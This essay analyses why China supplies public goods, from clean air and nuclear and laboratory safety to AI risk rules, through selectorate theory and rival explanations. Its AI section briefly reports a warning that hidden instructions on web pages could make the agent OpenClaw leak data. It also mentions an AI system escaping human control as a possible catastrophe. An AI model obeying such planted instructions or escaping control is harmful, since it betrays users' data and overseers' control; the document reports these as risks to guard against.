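A coal-fired power station emits sulphur dioxide, which harms people nearby, and carbon dioxide, which is harmless to breathe at ordinary outdoor levels but warms the planet. *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter*, a satellite study of sulphur dioxide, estimated that China emitted 12–16 grams of the gas per kilogram of coal in 2005–2007. By about 2015 the figure had fallen to 2–3 grams, while India's had hardly changed. Part of this fall happened before the war on pollution. China then tightened its limits for coal power stations again, and *Did an Ultra-Low Emissions Policy on Coal-Fueled Thermal Power* found that the new rules reduced sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and smoke dust.

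Scrubbers do not remove carbon dioxide, and burning a kilogram of coal that is 70% carbon produces about 2.6 kilograms of it. China's air became much cleaner between 2013 and 2024, but its carbon dioxide emissions rose by roughly a fifth.

A government that cared only about its own citizens would make this choice. China has about 17% of the world's people, so if climate damage fell equally on everyone, preventing 100 yuan of it would be worth only about 17 yuan to the Chinese public. Preventing 100 yuan of damage from soot is worth nearly the full 100 yuan to them, and people notice the benefit within months.

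China has also built more wind and solar power than any other country, and CREA identifies the switch to electric vehicles as a new reason for its cleaner air. But wind farms and electric cars support Chinese manufacturers and reduce the need for imported fuel, so the leadership would have good reasons to want them even if it did not care about the climate. A better test of its willingness to pay for a global public good would be an expensive policy that cut carbon and brought China none of these benefits.

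## Who is in the coalition and how long its leaders expect to rule

A small winning coalition may back policies that enrich the whole country because its own members profit from them, much as Chinese manufacturers profit from wind farms whether or not the leadership cares about the climate. The original selectorate theory rules this out by assuming that all supporters have the same preferences. In *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, Hanson and Gallagher (2012) call this assumption a basic flaw and argue that a ruler's policies depend on who belongs to the coalition rather than on its size.

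### How Deng changed the coalition

Suppose a leader with 100 supporters has 1 billion yuan to spend. He can pay each supporter 10 million yuan or build a port that opens the country to trade. Foreign competition through the port would cost a supporter who runs a protected state factory 5 million yuan, but a supporter who governs a coastal province would gain 15 million. A leader who depends on factory managers therefore hands out the money, while one who depends on coastal governors builds the port. W is 100 in both cases, so the formula W/(W + p) gives the same result for both leaders.

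Hanson and Gallagher think Deng Xiaoping moved China from the first kind of coalition towards the second. His government signed contracts that let provinces and state firms keep more of what they earned. Officials who gained from these contracts then supported further reform against hardliners and the central bureaucracy. Provincial leaders who had lost influence under Mao became more powerful in the Central Committee, while the size of the top bodies barely changed. Vietnam's reformers changed their coalition more directly, by splitting up provinces in a way that gave them a larger share of the seats on Vietnam's Central Committee.

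A change in the coalition's membership explains how a coalition of roughly constant size could support collective farming under Mao and markets under Deng. But if Deng chose supporters who would gain from reform, their tastes can't explain why he wanted reform. Composition better explains why the reforms lasted. This explanation can become circular if the only evidence that a coalition wanted growth is that the country grew. The Vietnamese case avoids this problem because researchers could see the reformers adding seats. Hanson and Gallagher set aside the problem of measuring coalitions in these countries, so their claim that the sizes were similar is a judgement rather than a finding.

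A defender of selectorate theory could reply that the governor's 15 million yuan is a private good and that the public benefits by accident. That reply would preserve the theory's claim about how leaders buy the support of small coalitions, but it would give up the prediction that everyone else does badly as a result.

### Rulers who expect to stay

A ruler's interest in growth depends on how long he expects to keep power. Olson (1993) compared rulers to bandits in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. Roving bandits take whatever they find, so nobody has a reason to produce much. A bandit who settles down and monopolises theft does better by taking a regular share as tax and providing order and other public goods that make his subjects more productive.

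Leaving aside interest, such a ruler seizes a factory if

value of the factory > yearly tax from it × years he expects to rule.

If a factory is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last five years seizes it and one who expects to last 20 leaves it alone. Public goods can require even more patience. If a road costs 100 and raises incomes by 30 a year, and the government collects a fifth of that, the ruler gains 6 a year and needs almost 17 years to recover the cost.

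Olson's argument fills a gap in selectorate theory, which explains little about what a leader does with the money he doesn't need to spend on supporters. A selfish leader who expects to rule for a long time would invest some of it in growth. But individual Chinese leaders fit the argument poorly. Mao ruled for 27 years and presided over the famine, whereas Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao presided over rapid growth although neither could expect to rule for life. The party as a whole has had a long horizon since 1949, but its policies have ranged from good to terrible. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, cites a similar objection from the political scientist Stephen Haber, that many long-ruling autocrats seized a great deal of property. A secure ruler has a reason to want growth, but he may still choose policies that prevent it.

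In *Dictadura, democracia y desarrollo* (1994), the Spanish version of his article, Olson also argued that autocracies rarely perform well for more than a generation because it is uncertain who will rule next. China had already grown fast for over three decades when Xi took office.

Leaders who expect to rule for a long time still achieve little if the government can't carry out their plans. Cao and Ward (2015), in *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, therefore add state capacity and the expected durability of the regime to selectorate theory. In their version, a government provides public goods only if it has both of these and a large coalition. They tested this on air pollution and found that stable, capable democracies controlled it better than autocracies did. They found little support for the original theory. China is an exception even to the modified theory because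 it has cleaned its air considerably without a large coalition, mostly after their study.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore

South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore built developmental states, in which a capable bureaucracy works with private firms to transform the economy. In *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States*, Doner, Ritchie and Slater (2005) argue that all three arose because their rulers faced a serious threat from abroad, had few natural resources, and had to placate a restive population. They call this combination systemic vulnerability.

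Each pressure makes the others harder to escape. A ruler with oil can pay for both weapons and social peace, and one without foreign enemies can spend less on the army. A ruler who has to pay for defence and keep the public content, with no easy source of revenue, needs a more productive economy, which gives him a reason to build competent institutions even if nobody can vote him out.

Rulers in the Philippines, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand never faced this combination, and Doner and colleagues argue that they could therefore neglect institutions beyond those that protected property and kept prices stable. Of the four countries, the Philippines fits selectorate theory least well, because it held competitive elections before 1972 and again after 1986 yet fell far behind South Korea and Taiwan. Doner and colleagues conclude that democracy improves government where it makes the elite feel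 vulnerable, and that other pressures can do the same.

North Korea is a problem for their account. Hanson and Gallagher point out that the two Koreas, China, Taiwan and Vietnam were all insecure and short of resources after the Second World War, and that their leaders badly wanted industry. Their coalitions differed. In South Korea and Taiwan, land reform had removed the old rural elite, and private business had a say in policy. Their export industries needed stable prices and an educated workforce, so public spending on schools and health care also benefited business. North Korea's coalition consisted of the ruler's relatives, party officials and the military. Its economy kept pace with the South's until the late 1970s, but the officials in charge of reforming the central plan also ran it, and a long decline ended in famine.

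Doner and colleagues could answer that North Koreans were not restive, because the state controlled their food. With so few countries to compare, it is hard to tell whether the coalition or the lack of popular pressure explains the difference.

China only partly fits the theory of systemic vulnerability. Mao's government had powerful enemies and little money, but it controlled the public too tightly for discontent to threaten it. Deng's reforms began as one external threat was receding, since the United States recognised the People's Republic in January 1979. By the late 1990s protests were multiplying and the government depended on a working population for its revenue, but an invasion was unlikely. Domestic pressures therefore explain more about China's reform era than foreign ones do.

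### Where the rural programmes came from

Pressure from a restive population is a weak explanation for the new rural programmes of the 2000s. The party-state abolished the farm tax, subsidised rural health schemes and introduced rural pensions, although few observers thought farmers threatened the regime. In *Why do Authoritarian Regimes Provide Public Goods?*, Duckett and Wang (2017) used official documents, leaders' speeches and interviews to trace how each policy came about. They credit policy communities (networks of officials, researchers and foreign organisations that develop proposals) and outside shocks that made leaders receptive.

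The health ministry began studying rural insurance in 1985, at first with the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. In the 1990s the leadership backed voluntary schemes, but these failed, partly because collecting contributions conflicted with Beijing's orders to stop local officials charging farmers arbitrary fees. Protests over those fees therefore helped to delay rural insurance. In 2000 the WHO embarrassed the leadership by ranking China 188th out of 191 countries for the fairness of its health financing. Researchers were also showing that medical bills drove rural families into poverty. Beijing approved subsidised schemes in 2002, SARS kept rural health on the agenda in 2003, and the schemes became national policy in 2006.

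Economic shocks helped the other two policies. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, economists such as Justin Yifu Lin argued that China relied too heavily on exports and that its farmers needed higher incomes and better social security so that they could buy more. Their reasoning became an argument for cutting the farm tax. Abolishing the tax also became cheaper as its share of government revenue fell from 4% in 1998 to less than 1% in 2004.

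Pensions took longer. Premier Zhu Rongji had blocked them after the 1997 crisis, apparently because he feared corruption and the cost of rescuing failed schemes. Ministry officials kept experimenting, and from 2006 to 2008 they worked with Japan's aid agency to study pilot schemes in eight counties. They had a proposal ready when the global financial crisis hit exports in 2008. Premier Wen Jiabao said in 2009 that pensions would make rural people "dare to consume and spend more".

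Duckett and Wang acknowledge that protest played some part, especially in the tax reform, since Beijing had monitored farmers' protests from at least 1996. Their evidence is most convincing on timing. The same proposals had advocates in the 1990s, but leaders did not fund them nationally until they looked affordable and served economic growth.

The account is less convincing about the size of the programmes. At the starting rate of 55 yuan a month, even 100 million pensioners would have received only 66 billion yuan a year, or about 0.2% of China's GDP in 2009. That amount could hardly make up for lost exports. A leader with a small coalition could afford the pensions, and the economic argument gave him a reason to provide them.

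### When insiders can remove a bad leader

Coalition members who profit from growth still need a way to remove a leader who harms it. Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, argue that autocracies succeed when insiders can remove a bad leader without losing power themselves. In their model, two groups compete for control of the government. The ruling group takes most of the revenue, and its insiders decide whether to keep the leader. If they remove him, the other group may seize power. The insiders also do not know whether a new leader would be better.

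After a bad policy, they remove the leader if

chance of losing power × cost of losing it < chance that the new leader is good × value of a good policy.

Suppose a good policy is worth 10 to each insider and a new leader has a 40% chance of being good. The expected gain from replacing a bad leader is then 4. If each insider would lose 50 by falling from power, they replace him only when the chance of falling is below 8%. A leader who knows they would replace him for governing badly has a reason to govern well. But if the group would certainly fall with him, each insider would lose 50 for an expected gain of 4, so they would keep him even if he governed badly.

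Besley and Kudamatsu's model assumes that insiders keep or lose power together, so it leaves out why the loyalty norm exists: individual supporters fear that a successor may drop them. The model's condition is therefore necessary, but it may not be enough unless party rules or customs protect members when the leader changes.

To test the argument, Besley and Kudamatsu looked for autocracies that had performed well over at least five years. Of 313 democratic and autocratic regimes, 35 autocracies were in the top fifth for economic growth. China since 1976 was among the few that also did well in health or schooling for their income. In the autocracies that grew fastest, leaders changed at a rate of 13% a year, compared with 7% in the others. This is hard to reconcile with Olson's theory, in which a ruler needs a long horizon, but it fits a system in which insiders replace leaders. However,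 turnover was not associated with success in health or schooling. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that insiders care less about public clinics and schools because they can pay for their own.

Some of the cases fit well. Communist Romania developed quickly while senior party officials could choose the leader. Nicolae Ceaușescu then made his wife second in command and groomed his son to succeed him, and nobody could stop his disastrous policies in the 1980s. In Guinea, the economy shrank under Ahmed Sékou Touré. When he died in 1984, the army overthrew the ruling party within days, which suggests that the party's leaders had good reason not to remove him. South Korea under Park Chung Hee does not fit. Park purged successive heads of his secret police, and no insider seems to have been able to threaten him until his secret police chief assassinated him in 1979. The pressure to perform came more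 from the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung, who nearly beat him in the 1971 election.

China's insiders could remove a general secretary. Besides replacing Hua Guofeng, they forced out Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang in the late 1980s, and the party stayed in power through the protests of 1989. But both men fell partly because insiders thought they were too tolerant of student protesters. Insiders who can safely remove a leader will enforce their own wishes, which match the public's far more on growth than on political freedom. It is also unclear whether anyone could discipline Deng, who held more power than the general secretaries he outlasted.

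### The growth penalty for personalist rule

Under personalist rule, one person or a tiny circle holds power unchecked by a party or other institutions. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025, revised 2026) reports that from 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in autocracies with stronger institutions and 1.37% in personalist autocracies. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes a country 64% richer after 50 years than it would otherwise have been.

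Personalist countries may differ in many other ways, so Blattman and colleagues also followed up to 177 countries over time. They estimated

log GDP per person = a × autocracy + b × personalist autocracy + effects of the country, the year and GDP in the previous four years.

Here a is the gap between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and b is the additional effect of personalist rule. Controlling for earlier GDP matters because countries often change regime during a slump. The estimates are causal only if these controls remove the other reasons why a country's income and regime might change together.

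They ran this with seven combinations of measures. The estimate of a was never distinguishable from zero. In three combinations b was clearly negative, a loss of about 0.9–1.1% of GDP per person in the first year after a change of regime. In the other four it ranged from −0.6% to 0.2% and was not distinguishable from zero. Whether a regime counts as personalist often depends on the measure, as it does for Mao's, and two of the three clear results use the same measure. So there is good evidence that some kinds of concentrated power reduce growth, but not that every measure of personalism captures the same danger.

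The likely causes also vary with the measure. On one measure, personalist rule is associated with less private investment and a nine-percentage-point higher chance of riots. On another, it is associated with lower school enrolment, higher child mortality and more civil war. Knutsen (2018), using data going back to 1789, likewise found that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist ones.

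Easterly doubts that rulers or political systems deserve much credit for fast growth. Growth varies far more within a leader's time in office than between leaders, and very high growth usually falls back towards the average. People also confuse the chance that a fast-growing country is an autocracy with the chance that an autocracy grows fast. If 20 of 200 autocracies and 5 of 100 democracies grow very fast, 80% of the fast growers are autocracies, but only 10% of autocracies are fast growers. *Leader Value Added*, by Easterly and Pennings, later found that few leaders had a measurable effect on growth, and that such leaders were no more common in autocracies than in democracies. These findings are compatible with a personalist penalty, because a difference of one percentage point can appear across many countries even when chance dominates growth in each. But they are a strong reason not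 to attribute China's growth to Deng's personal wisdom.

The penalty partly supports selectorate theory, since autocracies in which fewer people share power seem to do worse. The finding that institutionalised autocracies do about as well as democracies is harder for the theory to explain, because their coalitions are usually far smaller.

### What more personal power means for China

Blattman and colleagues count China after Mao as relatively institutionalised, but name Xi as a leader who has since removed checks on his own power. As his allies fill the top posts, more insiders owe their positions to him and could lose them if he fell. In Besley and Kudamatsu's inequality, these insiders expect to lose more by removing him, so they would put up with worse policies. The party is much more likely to survive its leader than Guinea's was, but an official who expects the next leader to purge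 Xi's allies may still fear losing his post.

Under Olson's argument, Xi's open-ended rule could make China's leaders care either more or less about long-term growth. Xi may care more about growth ten years from now than his predecessors did because he has no fixed date for leaving office. But he is 73 and has no obvious successor, and other officials may prefer quick gains if they don't know who will be in charge next.

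China's growth so far can't show whether Xi's rule carries a penalty of one percentage point. Growth has slowed to about 5% a year under him, but the workforce is ageing and the property market has slumped, and either could hide such a penalty or look like one. Blattman and colleagues' data end in 2010, two years before Xi took power.

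## Preventing rare disasters: nuclear power and laboratories

A ruler's time horizon matters even more for preventing a nuclear accident than for promoting growth. A railway carries passengers as soon as it opens, and closing factories can clear the air within months, but a safety system may run for decades without anyone knowing whether it has prevented a disaster.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear accident would cost 10 trillion yuan and that spending 60 billion now would cut its yearly chance from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The expected saving is

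10 trillion × (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) = 5 billion yuan a year.

The spending takes 12 years to pay for itself, so a leader who expects to rule for ten would skip it if he counted only his own time in office. Even without the spending, there is a 99% chance of no accident in those ten years.

Superiors also can't judge officials by results when disasters are rare. Limits on workplace deaths work up to a point because some workers die every year, but nearly every official will finish his career without a reactor accident, even if he was careless. Prevention therefore depends on a regulator that can stop a project for safety reasons when its own government wants the project and the accident may never happen.

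### Who has stopped nuclear projects

China had 59 commercial reactors at the end of 2025, which supplied 4.82% of its electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026). At least four more have entered service since, most recently the seventh unit at Tianwan on 1 December, as World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026) reports. The government wants 110 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, up from about 62 in 2025. CSIS's *China's Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the government has approved ten or more reactors a year since 2022 but missed its last three five-year targets.

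Within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, China's cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals for new plants and ordered safety checks on all existing ones. Approvals resumed only in October 2012. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*, an industry profile, reports that work continued on reactors already under construction, but that four approved units had to wait. A new safety plan included improvements at 41 reactors, at an estimated cost of 80 billion yuan, or about 2 billion each. The government also stopped approving an older design, although the industry had expected to build 57 reactors of that type.

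This was an expensive response to an accident in another country. But the cabinet's research office had given the leadership a similar warning two months before Fukushima, advising it to build fewer reactors of older designs and to strengthen the regulator. Nobody can know whether the leadership would have taken that advice without the accident, but the accident made a rare danger vivid enough to outweigh pressure from companies and provinces to build quickly.

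Inland plants have waited much longer. Companies had planned to start building some in 2011, but after the Fukushima accident, officials worried that the plants might pollute rivers or use too much water during droughts. The 2016–2020 plan called for preparatory work inland. The 2026–30 plan lists "coastal nuclear power" among its major projects, according to Xinhua's *China's installed nuclear power capacity exceeds 120 mln kilowatts* (2026), which suggests that the inland halt continues. This halt is better evidence of caution than the 2011 pause because it has lasted long after the initial shock. It has also cost fairly little, since companies could build on the coast instead.

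Residents have stopped projects too. In July 2013 Jiangmen, in Guangdong, cancelled a 37-billion-yuan uranium processing plant a day after a protest march. In August 2016 Lianyungang, a port city in Jiangsu, suspended plans for a plant to reprocess spent nuclear fuel after several days of demonstrations. Lianyungang also has the Tianwan nuclear power station, which will be the world's largest when its eighth unit opens. Protest can block a new project that frightens people, but it does little to make an existing plant safer.

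The regulator itself has at least occasionally stopped work. China built two French-designed reactors at Taishan, in Guangdong, while other companies built the same model in Finland and France. Whenever European regulators found a defect, the Chinese regulator halted work at Taishan for tests, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). It did use its power over a prestigious project, but in response to defects that others had found.

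### The regulator's independence and staff

The National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) licenses each plant from the choice of site to operation. It belongs to the environment ministry, where its head, Dong Baotong, is also a vice-minister (Hou 2026, *China safely expands nuclear power capacity*). This separates it from the agencies that promote nuclear power. In 2011 the cabinet's research office wanted to separate it further by putting it directly under the cabinet, but the NNSA would still have answered to the body that approves new reactors.

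Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, have reviewed China's regulatory system several times at the government's invitation. In 2016 they asked China to write the regulator's independence and transparency into law, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Nuclear Safety Law followed in 2017. *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China*, the text published by LexisNexis, makes "independent regulation" a principle of nuclear safety and gives operators overall responsibility for safety.

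A broader Atomic Energy Law, which took effect in January 2026, is meant both to promote atomic energy and to ensure its safe use, according to China Daily's *New law strengthens China's atomic energy oversight* (2025). NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the law's main drafters as the industry ministry and the China Atomic Energy Authority, which oversees the nuclear industry. The law had been on the legislature's agenda since the 1990s, but China passed a law on nuclear safety well before this one on developing the industry.

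Staffing is a clearer weakness than the law. In 2011 the research office found that most countries employed 30–40 regulators per reactor. The NNSA had about 1,000 people, and the office said this number had to more than quadruple by 2020. The State Council Information Office's *Nuclear Safety in China* (2019) still put central staff at 1,000, including 100 at headquarters, or about 21 for each of the 47 reactors then running. Nearly 9,000 others worked elsewhere in the country, but local regulators deal mainly with radiation safety in their own areas. China may need fewer people per reactor than other countries because it builds many units to the same design. But if it reaches roughly 100 reactors by 2030, 1,000 people would be only about ten per reactor.

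The IAEA (2025) reports that a team of 24 experts completed another review of China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, in July 2025. The team called the regulator capable and independent and praised its use of AI to save staff time, but warned that recruitment had to keep up with construction. It also recommended a documented process for planning inspections and a full programme for overseeing safety culture, meaning whether staff put safety first and report mistakes. A regulator with so many reactors needs these basic tools. Reviewers can't force China to adopt their advice, but their visits give the NNSA outside support when it asks for more money or staff.

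### Reported incidents

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0, for deviations with no safety significance, to 7, for accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima. According to the government's 2019 paper, Chinese power reactors had run for more than 300 reactor-years without an event at Level 2 or above. Smaller failures have sometimes taken a long time to become public.

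In March 2015 a pump failed at the Yangjiang plant in Guangdong, and the operators on duty hid the failure. The plant's owner, China General Nuclear (CGN), said it learned of the failure only in February 2016, during an internal inspection. Chen recounts in *Technician shortage in China 'threatens nuclear plant safety'* that the environment ministry made the case public that May. The team leader lost his senior operator's licence, and three others received warnings. The system caught the cover-up, but only after 11 months, and experts said that safeguards should have made such a cover-up impossible.

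In 2021 the public learned of a problem at Taishan through a foreign company. Gas from damaged fuel rods had built up in the first reactor's cooling water. CNN reported that Framatome, the plant's French designer, had warned that the NNSA was raising the radiation limits outside the plant to avoid a shutdown. The environment ministry denied this, according to The Express Tribune's *China says no leak at nuclear plant, no change to detection standards*. The ministry's statement of 16 June was the first official explanation of the problem (S&P Global, *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods*, 2021).

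About five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had failed, well below the 0.25%, or about 150, that the design allowed for. But the French utility EDF, which owns 30% of the plant, said it would have shut the reactor down if it had been in France, according to NucNet (2021). CGN stopped the reactor at the end of July and kept it offline for about a year. The two sides may have had different standards for a minor fault, so the case doesn't prove that China ran the reactor dangerously. But the public relied heavily on a foreign partner for the news, and most Chinese plants don't have one.

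Reporting of nuclear events near Hong Kong now looks more routine. In 2026 Guangdong's nuclear emergency office notified the Hong Kong government of a small water leak at Taishan, a Level 0 event and the second reported there that year.

### Laboratory accidents

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes can also cause widespread disasters. In spring 2004, less than a year after China had contained SARS, the virus escaped from the national virology institute in Beijing. Researchers had taken samples out of a high-security laboratory and worked on them in an ordinary one, believing without a proper check that the virus was dead. Two researchers fell ill, and the infection spread to a nurse and to one researcher's mother, who died. The WHO counted nine cases. The head of the China CDC, which ran the institute, lost his post.

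That November the cabinet issued national rules that divide laboratories working with disease-causing microbes into four safety levels. Laboratories at the upper two levels may handle the most dangerous microbes, but they need national accreditation and separate approval for such work. Those at the lower two levels only have to register with city authorities. The rules are therefore strictest for laboratories that hold the most dangerous material, although the 2004 infections happened because such material had left one.

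In the summer of 2019 a factory in Lanzhou, in north-west China, used expired disinfectant while making a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can cause fever and lasting joint pain. People usually catch it from livestock. The disinfectant failed to sterilise the factory's waste gas, and the wind carried live bacteria over the neighbourhood. The leak came to light that winter, after students at a nearby veterinary institute tested positive. In September 2020 the city's health commission reported 3,245 infections, and by the end of November more than 10,000 people had tested positive. Because vaccine factories can also leak bacteria, biosafety officials have to watch many more sites than research laboratories.

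Some scientists and intelligence agencies think COVID-19 first reached people from an infected animal, while others think it came from a laboratory accident in Wuhan. The public evidence has not settled the question, and China has not released all the data that WHO investigators requested.

The legislature began debating a Biosecurity Law in October 2019, before the Wuhan outbreak, and the law took effect in April 2021. It bans individuals from setting up laboratories for disease-causing microbes and lower-level laboratories from doing experiments reserved for higher-level ones. Lawmakers amended it in April 2024, mainly to reflect a reorganisation of ministries, and the cabinet revised the 2004 laboratory rules that December.

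### Why laboratories are harder to regulate

China's nuclear regulator deals with a handful of large state companies, two of which, CGN and China National Nuclear Corporation, run most of the reactors. Each company has a strong reason to care about the others' safety, because an accident at any plant could stop approvals for all of them, as Fukushima did. In 2014 the five largest nuclear utilities agreed to help each other in emergencies. A university laboratory has much less reason to care about safety at a vaccine factory in another province.

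Fukushima also gave officials a clear example of how a reactor can ruin a region. A large release of radiation can't stay secret for long, since other countries can detect it in the air. A laboratory accident is harder to recognise, because a researcher who catches a disease at work may look like any other patient.

Reactors also face stronger international scrutiny than laboratories. China invites IAEA teams and must report on its plants under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose other members can question its report. China and ten other countries submitted their latest reports late, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026). The WHO publishes a manual on laboratory safety, but no similar treaty requires countries to defend their laboratories' safety to one another.

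These differences help explain why China's caution about reactors may not extend to other rare dangers. Its leaders spent heavily on nuclear safety when a foreign disaster had shown them how damaging an accident could be, only a few companies had to comply, and outsiders could check part of the result. None of this requires a large winning coalition. Selectorate theory can also explain some of the effort, because most plants are on the crowded coast and leaders can't privately protect themselves from the political and economic effects of an accident there.

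### How far to trust a clean record

China's record of no serious nuclear accident is almost certainly true, because such an accident would be nearly impossible to hide. But it is weak evidence of safety. Designers of a common older Chinese reactor calculated that its core would melt about once in 100,000 years of operation. If they were right, 300 reactor-years would pass without a meltdown 99.7% of the time. If the true risk were 100 times higher, the chance of a clean record would still be

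(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰ = 74%.

Yet at that higher risk, a fleet of 60 reactors would have a meltdown about every 17 years.

Minor events are more useful for judging safety, because they are common enough to reveal bad habits before a disaster. They are also much easier to conceal, as the Yangjiang operators showed. For 2025, France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, lists 27 Level 1 events in the region around Lyon, and 11 at Level 1 and one at Level 2 in Centre-Val de Loire, another region with four nuclear power stations. Some of these events happened outside power stations. The long lists show that French operators report many small mistakes, not that French reactors are more dangerous than Chinese ones, so an absence of reports could be a sign of concealment.

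For Chinese laboratories, a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety. If five laboratory workers catch infections that don't spread, and each case has a 20% chance of becoming public, there is about a one-in-three chance that the public hears of none of them. A rise in reported infections could therefore be good news if it happened because people had become less afraid to report them.

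## What the explanations predict about China's spending on AI risk reduction

AI risk reduction means spending, rules or restraint intended to lower the chance of severe harm from AI systems. As with reactor and laboratory safety, success is mostly invisible, and no AI accident has yet alarmed China's leaders as Fukushima did. Before such an accident, China's spending on risk reduction depends heavily on what its leaders want, and the rival explanations of its public goods disagree about that.

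### Who benefits from safer AI

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and China's rules on AI *anquan* pursue four quite different aims.

Political filters stop a chatbot from criticising the party or helping people organise. They protect the leadership and make the product worse for most users, so they aren't a public good in selectorate theory. They restrict a coordination good, as press censorship does.

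Rules that protect users are a public good within China because each rule covers everyone who uses the product. Examples are rules against fraud and against chatbots that encourage children to depend on them. Preventing domestic accidents and misuse, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, is also a public good. Senior officials can protect their own computers, but a long blackout would affect them too.

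Preventing a global catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, would benefit every country. Most of the benefit would go to people outside China, as with cuts in carbon dioxide, but a self-interested government has more reason to prevent a catastrophe than to cut emissions because China's own losses could be enormous. Suppose a catastrophe would cost China 500 trillion yuan, about three and a half years of its GDP. A measure that lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would then be worth 50 billion yuan a year to China alone.

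### The predictions

The predictions in this table are inferences from the rival explanations, not claims by the researchers who proposed them.

| Explanation | Political output | Users | Accidents and misuse at home | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selectorate theory | Little, since outsiders can't remove the leader | Cheap measures only | Some, where insiders share the danger | Substantial, if leaders believe in the danger |
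| Fear of unrest | Heavy controls | Action on harms that could unite angry people | Action on disruption that could bring out crowds | Little, unless the public is frightened |
| Performance legitimacy | Some, to hide failures | Well-publicised rules, especially for children | Little before a visible accident, much after it | Summits and declarations more than quiet testing |
| Cadre evaluation | Tests and filings that officials can count | Removal of banned products | Little for accidents too rare to score | Almost nothing |
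| Coalition composition | Strict, if security officials matter | Rules that industry can bear | Strong network defence | Little that slows industry |
| Leaders' horizons | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | More, if leaders expect to rule for long | More, if they expect the danger while they still rule |

The original theory's prediction about catastrophe makes sense even for a government with a small coalition, because private rewards can't replace protection from a catastrophe, just as they can't replace epidemic control. The prediction in the row on coalition composition depends on security agencies and industrial planners having more influence than ordinary users, which is plausible but hard to verify. The row on cadre evaluation covers only how well officials would carry out their leaders' wishes.

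Each explanation would be in trouble if the record showed the following.

| Explanation | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Original selectorate theory | Costly protection for ordinary users that insiders don't need |
| Fear of unrest | Looser political filters alongside expensive rules on harms nobody protests about |
| Performance legitimacy | Large, lasting spending that the government doesn't publicise |
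| Cadre evaluation | Officials blocking a profitable model when no target requires it |
| Coalition composition | Expensive limits on industry that no powerful group wants |
| Leaders' horizons | Little spending by leaders who expect a catastrophe during their own rule |

### Where the state can stop a release

China's strictest controls on AI concern what chatbots tell the public. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose service could influence public opinion must put it through a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator can keep a chatbot off the market by not accepting the filing.

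The measures exempt research and any system that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A company could therefore build a model that helps design viruses and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

The tests are also better at finding common faults than rare dangers. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) told developers to check a model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. If a model gives useful help with a weapon once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 questions will miss it about 90% of the time.

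Fear of unrest explains this emphasis best, and cadre evaluation helps explain the pass mark. The original theory explains the emphasis least well, because it predicts little control of output. Chinese specialists focus on what the rules cover. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that experts and people in the industry still concentrate on practical matters such as model filing, content compliance and American chip restrictions.

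### Children, agents and hackers

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests models and follows Chinese policy, describes new rules on AI companions in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Companies may no longer offer minors virtual partners or family members. The government also dropped draft requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The ban is a visible protection, as performance legitimacy predicts. The concession fits a coalition in which industry has influence, although the text of the rules doesn't show who asked for the change.

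Officials have also responded quickly to AI agents, which act on a user's computer as well as answering questions. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the popular agent OpenClaw leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on OpenClaw's dangers. The topic passed a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Such warnings cost almost nothing and reach many people, so nearly every explanation would predict them.

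The legal basis for preventing AI accidents is still general. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause that commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring, but the clause sets no particular tests for developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers the clause and a standard for responding to AI emergencies. The national emergency plan, which the party and the cabinet revised in 2025, also includes AI risks.

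Government bodies have begun to test AI models, mostly on a voluntary basis. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. Authorities have also started building a national safety benchmark, which will address problems such as data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

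### Official warnings about catastrophe

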